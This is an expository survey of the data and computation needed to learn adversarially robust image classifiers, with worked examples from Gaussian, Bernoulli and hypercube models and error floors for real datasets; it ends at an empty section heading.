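# The data and computation needed to learn adversarially robust classifiers

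## What robust learning asks for and how its cost is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, for example "cat" or "ship" to a photograph. Neural networks do this very accurately on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can alter most of those photographs so slightly that a person sees no difference and the network returns a wrong label. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. The survey *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) mentions other cases, such as a stop sign that a network labels as a speed limit sign and malicious software edited to evade a security filter. In all these cases the attacker acts after training and changes only the input.

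Work on such attacks goes back more than two decades, but it grew quickly after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues published pairs of near-identical images that networks labelled differently. Defences have lagged behind attacks since then. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, ordinary accuracy was close to 100% by 2024, while the best accuracy under attack was 74%, reported by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. One explanation for the gap is that learning a robust classifier takes more training examples or more computation than learning an ordinary one. Testing that explanation requires a precise definition of what a robust learner has to achieve.

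### Standard error and robust error

Suppose that examples (x, y), each an input with its correct label, come from some unknown distribution. The standard error of a classifier f is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example:

standard error = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ]

The attacker may replace x with any member of a perturbation set U(x), which contains x itself. The robust error is the probability that at least one member of that set fools the classifier:

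robust error = Pr[ there is a z in U(x) with f(z) ≠ y ]

Robust error can therefore never be lower than standard error. Robust accuracy is one minus robust error. For images, U(x) usually contains everything within a fixed distance r of x, where r is the attacker's budget. Under the ℓ∞ distance, no pixel value may change by more than r. The usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it over many.

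A one-dimensional example shows how standard and robust error can differ. Let x be a number drawn uniformly from two intervals, 0 to 4 (label 0) and 6 to 10 (label 1), and let the attacker move it by at most 1. A classifier that predicts label 1 when x is at least 5.4 has zero standard error, because no data fall between 4 and 6. But the attacker can push any point between 6 and 6.4 below the threshold. Those points make up 0.4 of a total length of 8, so the robust error is 5%. Any threshold between 4 and 6 gives zero standard error, but only a threshold of exactly 5 also gives zero robust error.

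### Which label counts as correct after the change

The definition above compares f(z) with the original label y, which is reasonable as long as small changes never alter the input's true label. If they can, it may be fairer to compare f(z) with the true label of z. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) compared these two definitions with a third, based only on whether the prediction changes. They found that the three can give significantly different answers even for simple logical rules, and they recommended the true-label version because every adversarial example it counts is actually misclassified.

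The two senses of robust error differ when the gap in the example is closed. If x is uniform on 0 to 10 and the true label switches at 5, the classifier with its threshold at 5 matches the true label everywhere, so its robust error in the true-label sense is zero. In the original-label sense it is 20%, because the attacker can move any point between 4 and 6 across the boundary.

The two versions coincide when no change within the budget alters the true label. The true-label version is hard to use in practice because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, labels for the altered inputs are usually unavailable. Experiments therefore nearly always use the original label, and "robust error" here means error measured against that label unless otherwise stated.

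### Learning from a finite sample

A learner's sample complexity is the number of training examples it needs to reach a given error with high probability. The theory usually compares the learner with a fixed class of classifiers, such as all thresholds on a line or all networks of one architecture. In the realizable setting, some member of the class has zero error, or zero robust error in the robust problem. In the agnostic setting, there may be no such member, and the learner must achieve error within ε of the best member's. A proper learner must output a member of the class, while an improper learner may output any classifier, such as a majority vote of several members.

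For ordinary learning, one number largely settles the matter. The VC dimension d of a class is the size of the largest set of points that its members can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1: a threshold can give a single point either label, but it can never label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, an ordinary learner needs a number of examples proportional to

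(d + log(1/δ)) / ε in the realizable setting, and (d + log(1/δ)) / ε² in the agnostic setting.

So halving the permitted error doubles the data needed in the first case and quadruples it in the second. These rates are distribution-free, meaning that they describe the worst data distribution, and a particular distribution may need much less data.

The natural robust method is robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), which picks the member of the class with the fewest robust errors on the training set. Suppose that, in the example with the gap, the nearest training points on either side lie at 3.7 and 6.2. RERM then accepts any threshold between 4.7 and 5.2, whereas an ordinary learner accepts any threshold between 3.7 and 6.2. The worst threshold RERM could pick has a robust error of 3.75%, which equals the standard error of the worst threshold the ordinary learner could pick. On this task,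 robustness requires a different choice of threshold but no additional data. Much of the theory concerns whether this is typical.

For a neural network, nobody can carry out RERM exactly. Adversarial training is the practical substitute, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, treat RERM as its formal counterpart. It looks for network weights θ that solve a min-max problem:

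minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over z in U(x) of L( f(z; θ), y ) ]

Here L is a smooth penalty for wrong or hesitant answers, which stands in for the count of errors. The inner maximum is the attack, and the usual way to approximate it is projected gradient descent:

1. Start from a random point z in U(x).
2. Compute the gradient of L with respect to the input, which gives the direction for each pixel that makes the network's answer worse.
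3. Move every pixel a small step α in that direction: z ← z + α · sign(gradient).
4. If z has left U(x), project it back, so that no pixel has changed by more than r.
5. Repeat, then update the weights θ to reduce the penalty on the final z.

Bartoldson and colleagues use ten attack steps of size 2/255 within a perturbation budget of 8/255, and they put the computation for such a training iteration at nine times that of a regular one. The attack only approximates the worst case, both in training and in evaluation. A network that withstands one attack may fail against a better one, so accuracy measured under attack is an upper estimate of robust accuracy. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite a long series of defences that later attacks broke.

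### Four possible explanations

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four mutually exclusive reasons why every known classification algorithm might be vulnerable:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. A robust classifier exists, but identifying it takes too much training data.
3. A limited amount of data is enough in principle, but the computation is intractable.
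4. The right algorithm exists and nobody has found it yet.

"Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints" offers evidence against the second explanation, that robust learning needs too much data. It also constructs a task on which the third, that robust learning needs too much computation, holds for a broad family of algorithms. The four explanations exclude one another only for a given task, since one task can require too much data and another too much computation. A theorem about an artificial task therefore does not establish which explanation applies to photographs. The first explanation has to be considered first, because if it were true of real images, there would be no robust classifier to learn, however much data and computation were available.

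### Whether robust classifiers exist at all

The argument for the first explanation relies on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assume that natural images are generated by drawing a latent vector of d independent Gaussian numbers and applying a smooth function g to it. Smooth here means that moving the latent vector by a distance t moves the image by at most L·t, for some constant L.

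Any classifier of images now also divides the latent space into regions, one for each predicted label. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how well it can keep those regions apart. Among all regions of a given probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least when it expands by a fixed distance. If a region has probability 1/2, the points within distance 2 of it have a combined probability of at least 97.7%, whatever its shape and whatever the dimension. So if no predicted class covers more than half the data, most points lie close to a region with a different label. In terms of images,

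Pr[ some change of size at most η alters the prediction ] ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp( −(η/L)² / 2 )

With η = 2L, the right-hand side is about 0.83. A typical latent vector has length close to √d, and so does a typical image after rescaling, so a change of size 2L is a fraction 2L/√d of the image's length. With L = 1, this fraction is 20% for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. For smooth, high-dimensional data, the change needed to fool the classifier therefore becomes negligible relative to the image.

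The theorem is about changes of prediction, but it also limits robust accuracy. If f(x) and f(z) differ, they cannot both equal y, so each such point is also a robust error under the original-label definition.

Fawzi and colleagues trained an image generator with d = 100 and computed this limit for two datasets. On CIFAR-10, a change of 10% of the image's norm is enough to alter any classifier's prediction for at least a quarter of the images. The corresponding figure for an adversarially trained network was 0.2%. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, the limit was 36% and the most robust network they tested reached 1.4%. The geometric limit may well be real, but it cannot explain why these networks failed, because they failed at changes 25 to 50 times smaller.

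The other reply is that people recognise slightly altered photographs with little trouble, so at least one robust classifier of natural images seems to exist. Bubeck and colleagues infer that the constant L for real images may be prohibitively large, in which case the theorem puts no useful limit on robustness. Fawzi and colleagues had already noted that either small changes fool people as well, or smooth, high-dimensional generators are the wrong model of natural images. Their result is best read as conditional on that model, and the evidence from human vision counts against the model.

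Related impossibility results have the same weakness. Diochnos and colleagues consider inputs that are uniformly random strings of n bits. They prove that for any classifier with a 1% error rate, an attacker who flips about 1.17√n bits can raise the error to 50%. For n = 10,000 that is 117 bits, and the errors are real mistakes under the true-label definition. But photographs are not uniformly random bit strings, and Diochnos and colleagues say that such bounds do not cover images or voices. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) similarly criticizes several earlier bounds, whose authors ran no experiments to check that their assumptions hold for real data.

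Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, work out what the data must look like for a robust classifier to exist. Points that a classifier labels robustly must lie at least r inside the region for their label, and in high dimensions the inside of a region is a tiny part of it. Shrinking the radius of a ball by 10% in 1,000 dimensions leaves about 10⁻⁴⁶ of its volume. So if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must place nearly all its probability on a set of exponentially small volume. The converse needs a stronger condition. If each class concentrates on its own small set, and the sets stay almost entirely more than 2r apart, then a robust classifier does exist. The impossibility theorems apply to data spread too evenly for this. (Part of the literature, including the survey by Xiong and colleagues, uses "concentration" for nearly the opposite property,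 the speed at which a region of errors grows when it expands, and there high concentration is bad for robustness.)

### Error floors for real images

One can measure whether images are in fact arranged this way. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) observe that if two examples with different labels have overlapping perturbation sets, the attacker can turn both into the same input, so every classifier must get at least one of them wrong. The largest number of such pairs that share no examples is therefore a lower bound on the number of robust errors, and they prove that for two classes some classifier reaches it.

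Formally, this is a problem of optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at least cost. Matching an example from one class with an example from the other costs 0 if their perturbation sets overlap and 1 if they do not. If C is the lowest achievable average cost and the classes are equally common, then

lowest possible robust error = (1 − C) / 2

In the one-dimensional example without the gap, the attacker can pair each point between 3 and 5 with the point 2 units to its right. This pairing matches two fifths of each class at zero cost, so C = 0.6 and the lower bound on robust error is 20%. The threshold at 5 attains this bound.

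To find the floor for real data, Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes, computed the distance between every pair of images from different classes, marked the pairs closer than twice the budget and solved the matching problem. They did this for CIFAR-10 and for two sets of greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Under the ℓ∞ distance, the floor was almost always zero. For the two greyscale sets, it rose only at a budget of 0.5, where the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. For CIFAR-10, it rose above zero only at budgets above 0.2, more than six times the usual budget. Under the ℓ2 distance, the floors rose within the range tested, but adversarially trained networks stayed above them, and the gap widened as the budget grew.

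The calculation is harder with more than two classes. Suppose three equally likely images come from three different classes. If their perturbation sets overlap only in pairs, a classifier that guesses at random between the two candidates is right half the time. If all three sets share a point, it can be right only a third of the time. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) record every such overlap and solve a linear program to find the floor. For all ten classes of CIFAR-10, the floor is zero at ℓ2 budgets of 1.0 and 2.0. The best certified models, which come with proofs of correctness under every allowed change, had error rates of 0.6 and 0.8 at those budgets. Certification exaggerates the shortfall because it counts every unproved case as an error, but networks tested with attacks also did badly.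 On a three-class version of CIFAR-10, adversarial training could not get much below an error of 0.6 at a budget where the floor was near zero. This error was measured on the training images, so a shortage of data cannot explain it.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion more directly, by measuring the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes. This distance must be more than twice the attack radius for the perturbation sets of such images not to overlap.

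| Dataset | Twice the usual attack radius | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The SVHN figure for training images excludes three of the 73,257 examples, which were duplicates or very noisy, and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of a large photograph collection, needed a similar clean-up. All four datasets easily meet the condition that classes be at least 2r apart. When they are, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is robust. An example starts at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other, so after a move of at most r it is still within r of its own class and at least r from any other.

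The nearest-class rule requires the full set of possible cats and ships, but a learner has only a sample of them. The table does not guarantee that a new photograph of a cat lies closer to a training cat than to a training ship. Yang and colleagues therefore claim only that images of different classes that are too close together to classify robustly must be rare, not that perfect robustness is achievable on the underlying distribution.

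People do not reach the floor of zero error. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed participants CIFAR-10 images altered to fool their best network, and estimated human accuracy at about 90%. In roughly a tenth of cases, the altered image no longer fitted its original label, so sensible answers counted as mistakes under the original-label definition. The floor can still be zero because a classifier could memorise which altered image came from which original. Such a classifier would be perfectly robust on the images already collected but could still fail on new ones.

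## The extra examples needed to separate two Gaussian classes robustly

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) worked out how many training examples a classifier needs to be robust on new inputs, for a task simple enough to analyse completely. The two classes are round clouds of points in a space of d dimensions. One example is enough to tell the clouds apart accurately, but doing so robustly takes a number of examples that grows almost as fast as √d, whatever the training method or architecture.

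### The Gaussian model

The model has an unknown vector θ of length √d, so a typical coordinate of θ has size about 1. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yθ + σg

where g is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers. Class +1 forms a spherical cloud around θ, class −1 forms one around −θ, and σ sets the width of both. The attacker may change each coordinate by at most ε.

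The learner has to estimate θ from n labelled examples. Multiplying each input by its label turns every example into a noisy copy of θ, and the obvious estimate w is the average of these copies. The learner then labels a new input by the sign of the inner product ⟨w, x⟩. With a single example, w = θ + σg, and

standard error ≈ Q( √d / (σ√(1 + σ²)) )

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal number exceeds t. If σ = c·d^(1/4), the ratio in brackets is close to 1/c² in any large dimension. Schmidt and colleagues chose this noise level for that reason. With c small enough, one example gives a standard error of at most 1%, with high probability, however large d is.

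However, the estimate w is mostly noise. Each coordinate of θ has size about 1, while the noise in each coordinate of w has size σ, which grows with d. The classifier works only because it combines weak evidence from many coordinates. An attacker can exploit this by moving every coordinate of the input by ε against the sign of the corresponding weight, which lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The noise in w increases this sum without helping to recognise the class.

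Averaging more examples reduces the noise. Schmidt and colleagues prove two bounds on how many it takes:

- The average of n examples has a robust error of at most 1% once n reaches a constant times ε²√d, for budgets up to 1/4. A single example is enough if ε is at most d^(−1/4)/4.
- Any learning algorithm with fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples has an expected robust error of almost 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

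### Why no learner can do better

The proof of the lower bound considers what the training data reveal about θ and shows that the attacker can cancel all of it.

1. Suppose that the coordinates of θ are themselves independent standard normal numbers, which gives θ a length close to √d. If every learner does badly on average over such vectors, then for every learner there is some θ on which it does badly.
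2. Let z̄ be the average of the n noisy copies of θ. By Bayes' rule, the data leave θ normally distributed around m = n/(σ² + n) · z̄, with variance σ²/(σ² + n) in each coordinate.
3. Given the data, a fresh example of class +1 therefore comes from a spherical Gaussian centred at m, and one of class −1 comes from a Gaussian of the same shape centred at −m.
4. Suppose that no coordinate of m is larger than ε in size. The attacker can then subtract m from every example of class +1 and add m to every example of class −1. Both classes now follow the same Gaussian, centred at the origin.
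5. The altered input carries no usable information about its label, so any classifier built from the data is wrong half the time.

It remains to find how often step 4 applies. Over random draws of θ and the data, m has the same distribution as √(n/(σ² + n)) · v, where v is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers. This gives

expected robust error ≥ ½ · Pr[ √(n/(σ² + n)) · max |vᵢ| ≤ ε ]

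The largest of d standard normal numbers exceeds 2√(2 log d) with probability at most 1/d. The bound is therefore at least ½(1 − 1/d) whenever n ≤ ε²σ² / (8 log d). Since σ² is of order √d, this condition on n gives the limit stated above.

The shift m depends only on the training data, so the attacker does not need to know the learning algorithm or the resulting classifier. The same vector, with its sign set by the class, works on every test example. Schmidt and colleagues connect this with the familiar observation that an adversarial example made for one neural network often fools another. The bound also covers an attacker who never looks at individual inputs and only moves the two class centres by m before testing.

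Robust classification is still possible in this setting, because the coordinates of θ have size about 1 and a budget of, say, 0.5 cannot cancel them. The attacker instead cancels m, the learner's estimate of θ, whose coordinates are much smaller when data are scarce. The remainder, θ − m, still separates the classes, but the learner cannot infer its direction from the data.

### A worked example

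The bound is easiest to check in a very high dimension, such as d = 10⁸, with σ² = 4,300 (σ ≈ 65.6) and ε = 0.5.

With one training example, the ratio in the formula for standard error is

10,000 / √(4,300 × 4,301) = 10,000 / 4,300.5 ≈ 2.33

and Q(2.33) is 1%.

With 32 examples, the factor in the lower bound is √(32/4,332) ≈ 0.0859. The largest absolute value among 10⁸ standard normal numbers is below t with probability (1 − 2Q(t))^(10⁸). This probability equals one half when Q(t) is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁹, so the median is t ≈ 5.79. Since 0.0859 × 5.79 ≈ 0.498 is just under the budget of 0.5, the attacker can cancel m completely at least half the time. The learner is wrong half the time when m is cancelled, so the expected robust error is at least ½ × ½ = 25% for any learner.

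A robust classifier does exist in this example. A learner who knew θ would use w = θ, which gives an average score of d. When θ has standard normal coordinates, ‖θ‖₁ is about 0.80d, so the attacker can lower the score by 0.40d. The remaining 0.60d is about 92 times the standard deviation of the noise, so the robust error is essentially zero. By contrast, a budget of about 0.02 is enough to raise the error of the classifier built from one example to 50%.

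The figure of 25% understates the difficulty, because the lower bound counts only the cases in which the attacker can cancel m completely. In the paper on optimal transport that supplied the error floors for real images, Bhagoji and colleagues also solved this learning problem exactly. When the attacker cannot cancel all of m, the best attack moves each coordinate of m towards zero by ε, stopping at zero. If m′ is what remains and s is the width of the clouds in step 3, the lowest possible robust error is the average of Q(‖m′‖/s) over the training data. The best learner uses m′ as its weights, so it ignores every coordinate that the attacker could erase. In the worked example, the formula gives these values:

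| Training examples | Standard error | Lowest possible robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 32 | below 10⁻³⁸ | 50% |
| 100 | below 10⁻³⁸ | 40% |
| 150 | below 10⁻³⁸ | 18% |
| 217 | below 10⁻³⁸ | 1% |

One example is enough for 1% standard error, but about 217 are needed for 1% robust error. With 217 examples, the best learner uses only about 2% of the coordinates. The plain average of the examples uses all the coordinates and needs about 890 examples to reach 1% robust error.

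The exact solution also closes the gap of log d between the two bounds of Schmidt and colleagues. For a fixed budget and very large d, the formula puts the requirement at order ε²√d / log d, so their lower bound has the right order and the extra factor of log d is the price of using the plain average. In dimensions closer to those of real images, the difference is much smaller. With d = 10,000 and σ² = 43, one example again gives about 1% standard error, and the best learner needs only about 11 for 1% robust error. (A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers.)

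### Binary data and the thresholding step

Schmidt and colleagues also studied a second model, the Bernoulli model, in which every coordinate of the input is +1 or −1. They had MNIST in mind, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Each class has a template, θ for class +1 and −θ for class −1, and each coordinate of an example agrees with its class template with probability ½ + τ. With τ of order d^(−1/4), one training example is again enough for 1% standard error.

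The average score of a linear classifier with weights w is at most 2τ‖w‖₁, and the attacker can lower the score by ε‖w‖₁. Even the ideal weights w = θ therefore fail once ε exceeds 2τ, and Schmidt and colleagues prove that above 3τ every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6. For smaller ε, a linear learner needs at least a constant times ε²d / log d examples. When ε is proportional to τ, this bound is again of order √d / log d.

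Thresholding, a simple nonlinear step that replaces each coordinate by its sign before classification, removes the need for extra examples. Every unaltered coordinate is +1 or −1, so a change smaller than 1 cannot alter its sign, and thresholding restores the original input. One example is then enough for 1% robust error at any ε below 1. In 10⁸ dimensions with τ = 0.0076, the ideal linear classifier fails at an ε of about 0.015, so the thresholded classifier withstands changes more than 60 times larger.

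The two models need equally little data for standard accuracy but very different amounts for robust accuracy, so standard sample complexity is a poor guide to robust sample complexity. The Bernoulli model also shows that the need for extra examples can come from the architecture rather than the task. The thresholding step builds in the fact that the inputs are binary, which the linear learner lacks, but contains no information about θ. Schmidt and colleagues found that such a step helped on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

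No similar step exists for the Gaussian model, where the best robust classifier is already linear, but knowledge about θ would help. Suppose the learner in the worked example had a list of a million candidate vectors, each made of independent standard normal numbers, and knew that θ was among them. The inner product of one labelled example with the right candidate is about 10⁸, while with a wrong one it is typically below a million in absolute value. One example would therefore be enough to identify θ and obtain an almost perfectly robust classifier. The lower bound applies to a learner that must handle nearly any θ. Convolutional networks already build in some assumptions about images, and Schmidt and colleagues suggest that stronger ones could reduce the data needed for robustness. They add that σ may be much smaller for real images than in their model, which would also make the task easier.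 For both reasons, the theorem proves that an unavoidable gap can exist but does not give its size for photographs.

The gap is also specific to labelled data. *Robust Alignment* (2026) shows that order √d additional unlabelled examples can fill it. The gap is consistent with Hanneke and Shaeiri's finding that robustness requires no extra examples in the worst case over all distributions. For linear classifiers, that worst case already requires order d examples, far more than √d, whereas ordinary learning on the Gaussian task needs exceptionally few.

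### Difficulty as a signal-to-noise ratio

The results so far assume spherical Gaussian classes, a particular noise level and a bound on the change to each coordinate. In *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) allow any covariance and any attack whose set of permitted changes is closed, convex and symmetric about zero. In their theory, the difficulty of the problem depends on one number, the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio.

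For clouds centred at μ and −μ with unit variance in every direction, the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio is 2‖μ‖, the distance between the centres. The attacker can move both centres towards each other. If z is the permitted change that comes closest to μ, then

adversarial signal-to-noise ratio = 2‖μ − z‖

For other covariances, the definition measures the same distance relative to the spread of the data. If this ratio is r, the lowest robust error any classifier can achieve is Q(r/2), even with full knowledge of the distribution.

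Dan and colleagues give an example that shows how the two ratios can differ. The data have 10,000 dimensions, and the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.06. In one task every coordinate of μ equals 0.06, and in the other a single coordinate equals 6 and the rest are zero. Both vectors have length 6, so the lowest standard error in both tasks is about one in a billion. In the first task, the attacker can erase the whole signal, and no classifier has a robust error below 50%. In the second, the attacker can only reduce 6 to 5.94, and the lowest robust error is still about one in a billion.

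The same ratio governs learning from data. Dan and colleagues study the excess robust error, meaning the difference between the learner's robust error and the lowest possible one. In the worst case over all tasks with ratio r, the best achievable excess is of order

e^(−r²/8) · d/n

up to lower-order factors in r. The algorithm that achieves it estimates the mean and covariance from the data, computes the attacker's best shift for those estimates, and builds a linear classifier from what is left of the mean. The matching lower bound comes from a reduction. An attacker who always applies the shift z turns the robust task into an ordinary task with centres μ − z and −(μ − z), so the robust learner can do no better than an ordinary learner on those weaker data.

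Ordinary learning has the same rate, with the ordinary ratio in place of the adversarial one. In this model, then, robustness costs extra data only because the attacker removes part of the signal. If the attacker may change x by a Euclidean distance of ε, the number of examples needed for a given excess error rises by a factor of about

e^(ε‖μ‖ − ε²/2)

With ‖μ‖ = 6, this factor is 1.8 for ε = 0.1 and about 245 for ε = 1. Dan and colleagues show that it can be exponential in d for large ‖μ‖ and ε. But the excess errors being compared may both be tiny. With ‖μ‖ = 6, ε = 1 and n = d, both are below one in 100,000, so the factor of 245 matters only to someone who needs still higher accuracy. Dan and colleagues' results also describe large samples, because their algorithm inverts an estimated covariance matrix, which takes more than d examples. Schmidt and colleagues studied the opposite case,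 with far more dimensions than examples.

Dan and colleagues also found that, as the data grow, the plain average converges to the best standard classifier, which is generally not the most robust one. In their simulations with 50 dimensions and up to 12,800 examples, the average's excess robust error levelled off above zero.

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, extends this work to a learner that has already trained on many related tasks. The learner is a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained adversarially on Gaussian tasks that share one mean and one covariance but each have their own random rotation. For a new task, the network receives N labelled, unaltered examples as part of its input and, without changing its weights, must classify a further input that an attacker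 has changed. Kumano proves that a deep enough network can come within order 1/N of the lowest possible robust error on every task in the family. Ordinary pretraining does not generally achieve this, even with unlimited tasks and examples. Adversarial pretraining removes the need for adversarial training on each new task, but robust prediction still needs extra examples. In a setting where one example is enough for standard prediction, robust prediction against changes of bounded Euclidean length needs order √d.

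### When more data widens the gap

*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) shows that a larger training set can widen the gap between robust and standard models, even though robust learning needs more data. This gap is the difference between the two models' losses on unaltered test inputs, so it measures how much robust training worsens ordinary performance and does not directly measure robust error.

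The analysis uses a Gaussian model in which coordinate j has mean μⱼ ≥ 0 in class +1. The loss is linear, −y⟨w, x⟩, with a cap on the size of each weight. Ordinary training gives each coordinate the largest permitted weight, with the sign of that coordinate's average in the data after each input is multiplied by its label. Adversarial training does the same if the average exceeds ε in absolute value, and otherwise sets the weight to zero.

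If ε is larger than every μⱼ, the gap grows with every additional example and approaches a positive limit. With few examples, noise pushes many of the averages above ε, and the robust model keeps those coordinates. With more examples, the averages settle near their true values below ε, and the robust model drops them, although they would have helped on unaltered inputs. The attacker can erase the entire signal in this case, so the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio is zero and no classifier has a robust error below 50%. Because the task is impossible, the growing gap does not show that a feasible one needs more data.

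Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, found that with a strong attacker, the robust model's own loss on unaltered inputs eventually rises as data are added. They prove a similar result for a two-dimensional task in which the loss counts errors. They also report an intermediate range of budgets, just below the signal, in which the loss falls, rises and falls again. The solution described above does not reproduce that pattern. When ε is below μⱼ, more data only make the model more likely to keep coordinate j with the right sign, so the loss can only fall.

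If ε is smaller than every positive μⱼ, the gap first widens and later shrinks to zero. When all coordinates have the same mean μ and noise σ, Chen and colleagues prove that it widens at least until n reaches

max( 3/2, 2 log( 1/(1 − ε/μ) ) ) · (σ/μ)²

With the worked example's values (μ = 1, σ² = 4,300 and ε = 0.5), this is 6,450 examples. By 100 examples, both models already classify unaltered inputs with almost no errors. The gap keeps widening for thousands more examples, with no visible effect on accuracy, because larger scores lower the linear loss even after every answer is correct.

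## Tasks where robustness needs exponentially more data or much larger networks

In the Gaussian model, learning a robust classifier takes roughly √d times as many training examples as learning an ordinary one. On other tasks the factor is exponential in d, and the robust classifier may also have to be exponentially larger. Many of these results use the same construction, in which the label is a complicated function of several large features, and one extra feature also reveals the label but is small enough for an attacker to erase. An ordinary learner can use the small feature and ignore the complicated function, but a robust learner has to learn that function.

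### A hypercube with a tiny extra feature

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, give a simple version with a short proof. The first d − 1 coordinates of an input are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, so together they pick a random corner of a hypercube. A function φ gives every corner a label, +1 or −1, and the last coordinate is

x_d = δ · φ(x₁, …, x_{d−1})

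for some small δ, such as 0.01. The sign of x_d is therefore always the correct label, and a classifier that reads it has 100% standard accuracy without any training. A robust classifier also exists: it rounds each of the first d − 1 coordinates to +1 or −1 and then applies φ. It withstands any change of Euclidean length below 1, which is 100 times δ in this case.

But the learner does not know φ. Prach and Lampert prove that for any number n of training examples, in d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 dimensions, every learning algorithm has robust accuracy below 51% on average over all functions φ, against an attacker with a budget of only δ.

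1. The attacker sets the last coordinate to zero. The altered input now shows only the corner.
2. If that corner occurred in the training data, the learner may know its label. At most n of the 2^(d−1) corners can have occurred, so this happens with probability at most n/2^(d−1).
3. If the corner is new, the training data contain no information about its label, because a random φ labels every corner independently. Any answer is wrong half the time.
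4. The average robust error is therefore at least ½ − n/2^d, and the choice of d makes n/2^d at most 1/128.

Since this is an average over all φ, every learner does at least this badly on some φ. Extra computation does not help, because the missing labels cannot be inferred from the data.

For n = 1,000,000, log₂ n is just under 20, so d = 27. The hypercube has 2²⁶, or about 67 million, corners, and a million examples cover at most 1.5% of them. The best a learner can do is memorise the corners it has seen, round each new input to its corner and guess when the corner is new. This gives the following averages:

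| Training examples | Share of corners seen | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.5% | 50.7% |
| 10 million | 14% | 57% |
| 100 million | 77% | 89% |
| 263 million | 98% | 99% |

Each additional large feature doubles the number of examples needed for robust learning. An ordinary learner needs very few, even if it does not know which coordinate determines the label. For a random φ, 13 examples are usually enough to identify that coordinate, because the chance that any of the other 26 coordinates, or its negative, matches all 13 labels is below 1%.

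An ordinary learner that never saw the last coordinate would do as badly as the robust one. The attack is hard to resist only because it removes a shortcut, and the task that remains is hard for any learner. As with the Gaussian task, this is consistent with Hanneke and Shaeiri's worst-case result. The class of all labellings of 67 million corners has a VC dimension of 67 million, so ordinary learning already needs on the order of 67 million examples in the worst case.

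### Nearest neighbours as an upper limit

Exponentially many examples are also sufficient, under mild conditions. Suppose that every coordinate lies between 0 and 1 and that some classifier is perfectly robust to ℓ∞ changes of up to 2r. Prach and Lampert prove that the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, then has an average robust accuracy of at least 99% against changes of up to r, once

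n ≥ 37 · ⌈1/(2r)⌉^d

The proof divides the space into ⌈1/(2r)⌉^d boxes with sides of at most 2r. Examples with different labels must be at least 4r apart, since otherwise no classifier could be robust at 2r. A training example in the same box as a test example is within 2r of it, so the two have the same label. After an attacker moves the test example by up to r, that training example is still within 3r, while every example with another label is at least 3r away. The rule can therefore fail only if the box contains no training example. With n training examples, a box of probability q adds at most q(1 − q)ⁿ to the probability of failure. This quantity is at most 1/(en), where e ≈ 2.718, so 37 training examples per box keep the total probability of failure below 1%.

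Both bounds are exponential in d, but they otherwise differ, and the upper one is far too large to be useful for images. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers per image and a budget of 8/255, it comes to about 10^3,700 examples. But images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. Prach and Lampert estimate an intrinsic dimension of about 28 for CIFAR-10 from how slowly the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks as data are added. At that dimension, halving the distance takes about 270 million (2²⁸) times as much data. Getting a neighbour within a Euclidean distance of about 1 would require at least 10³¹ images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 for training. These figures apply to a rule that uses no information about images except distance, and a learner with better assumptions may need far less data.

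### Why a robust classifier may have to be larger

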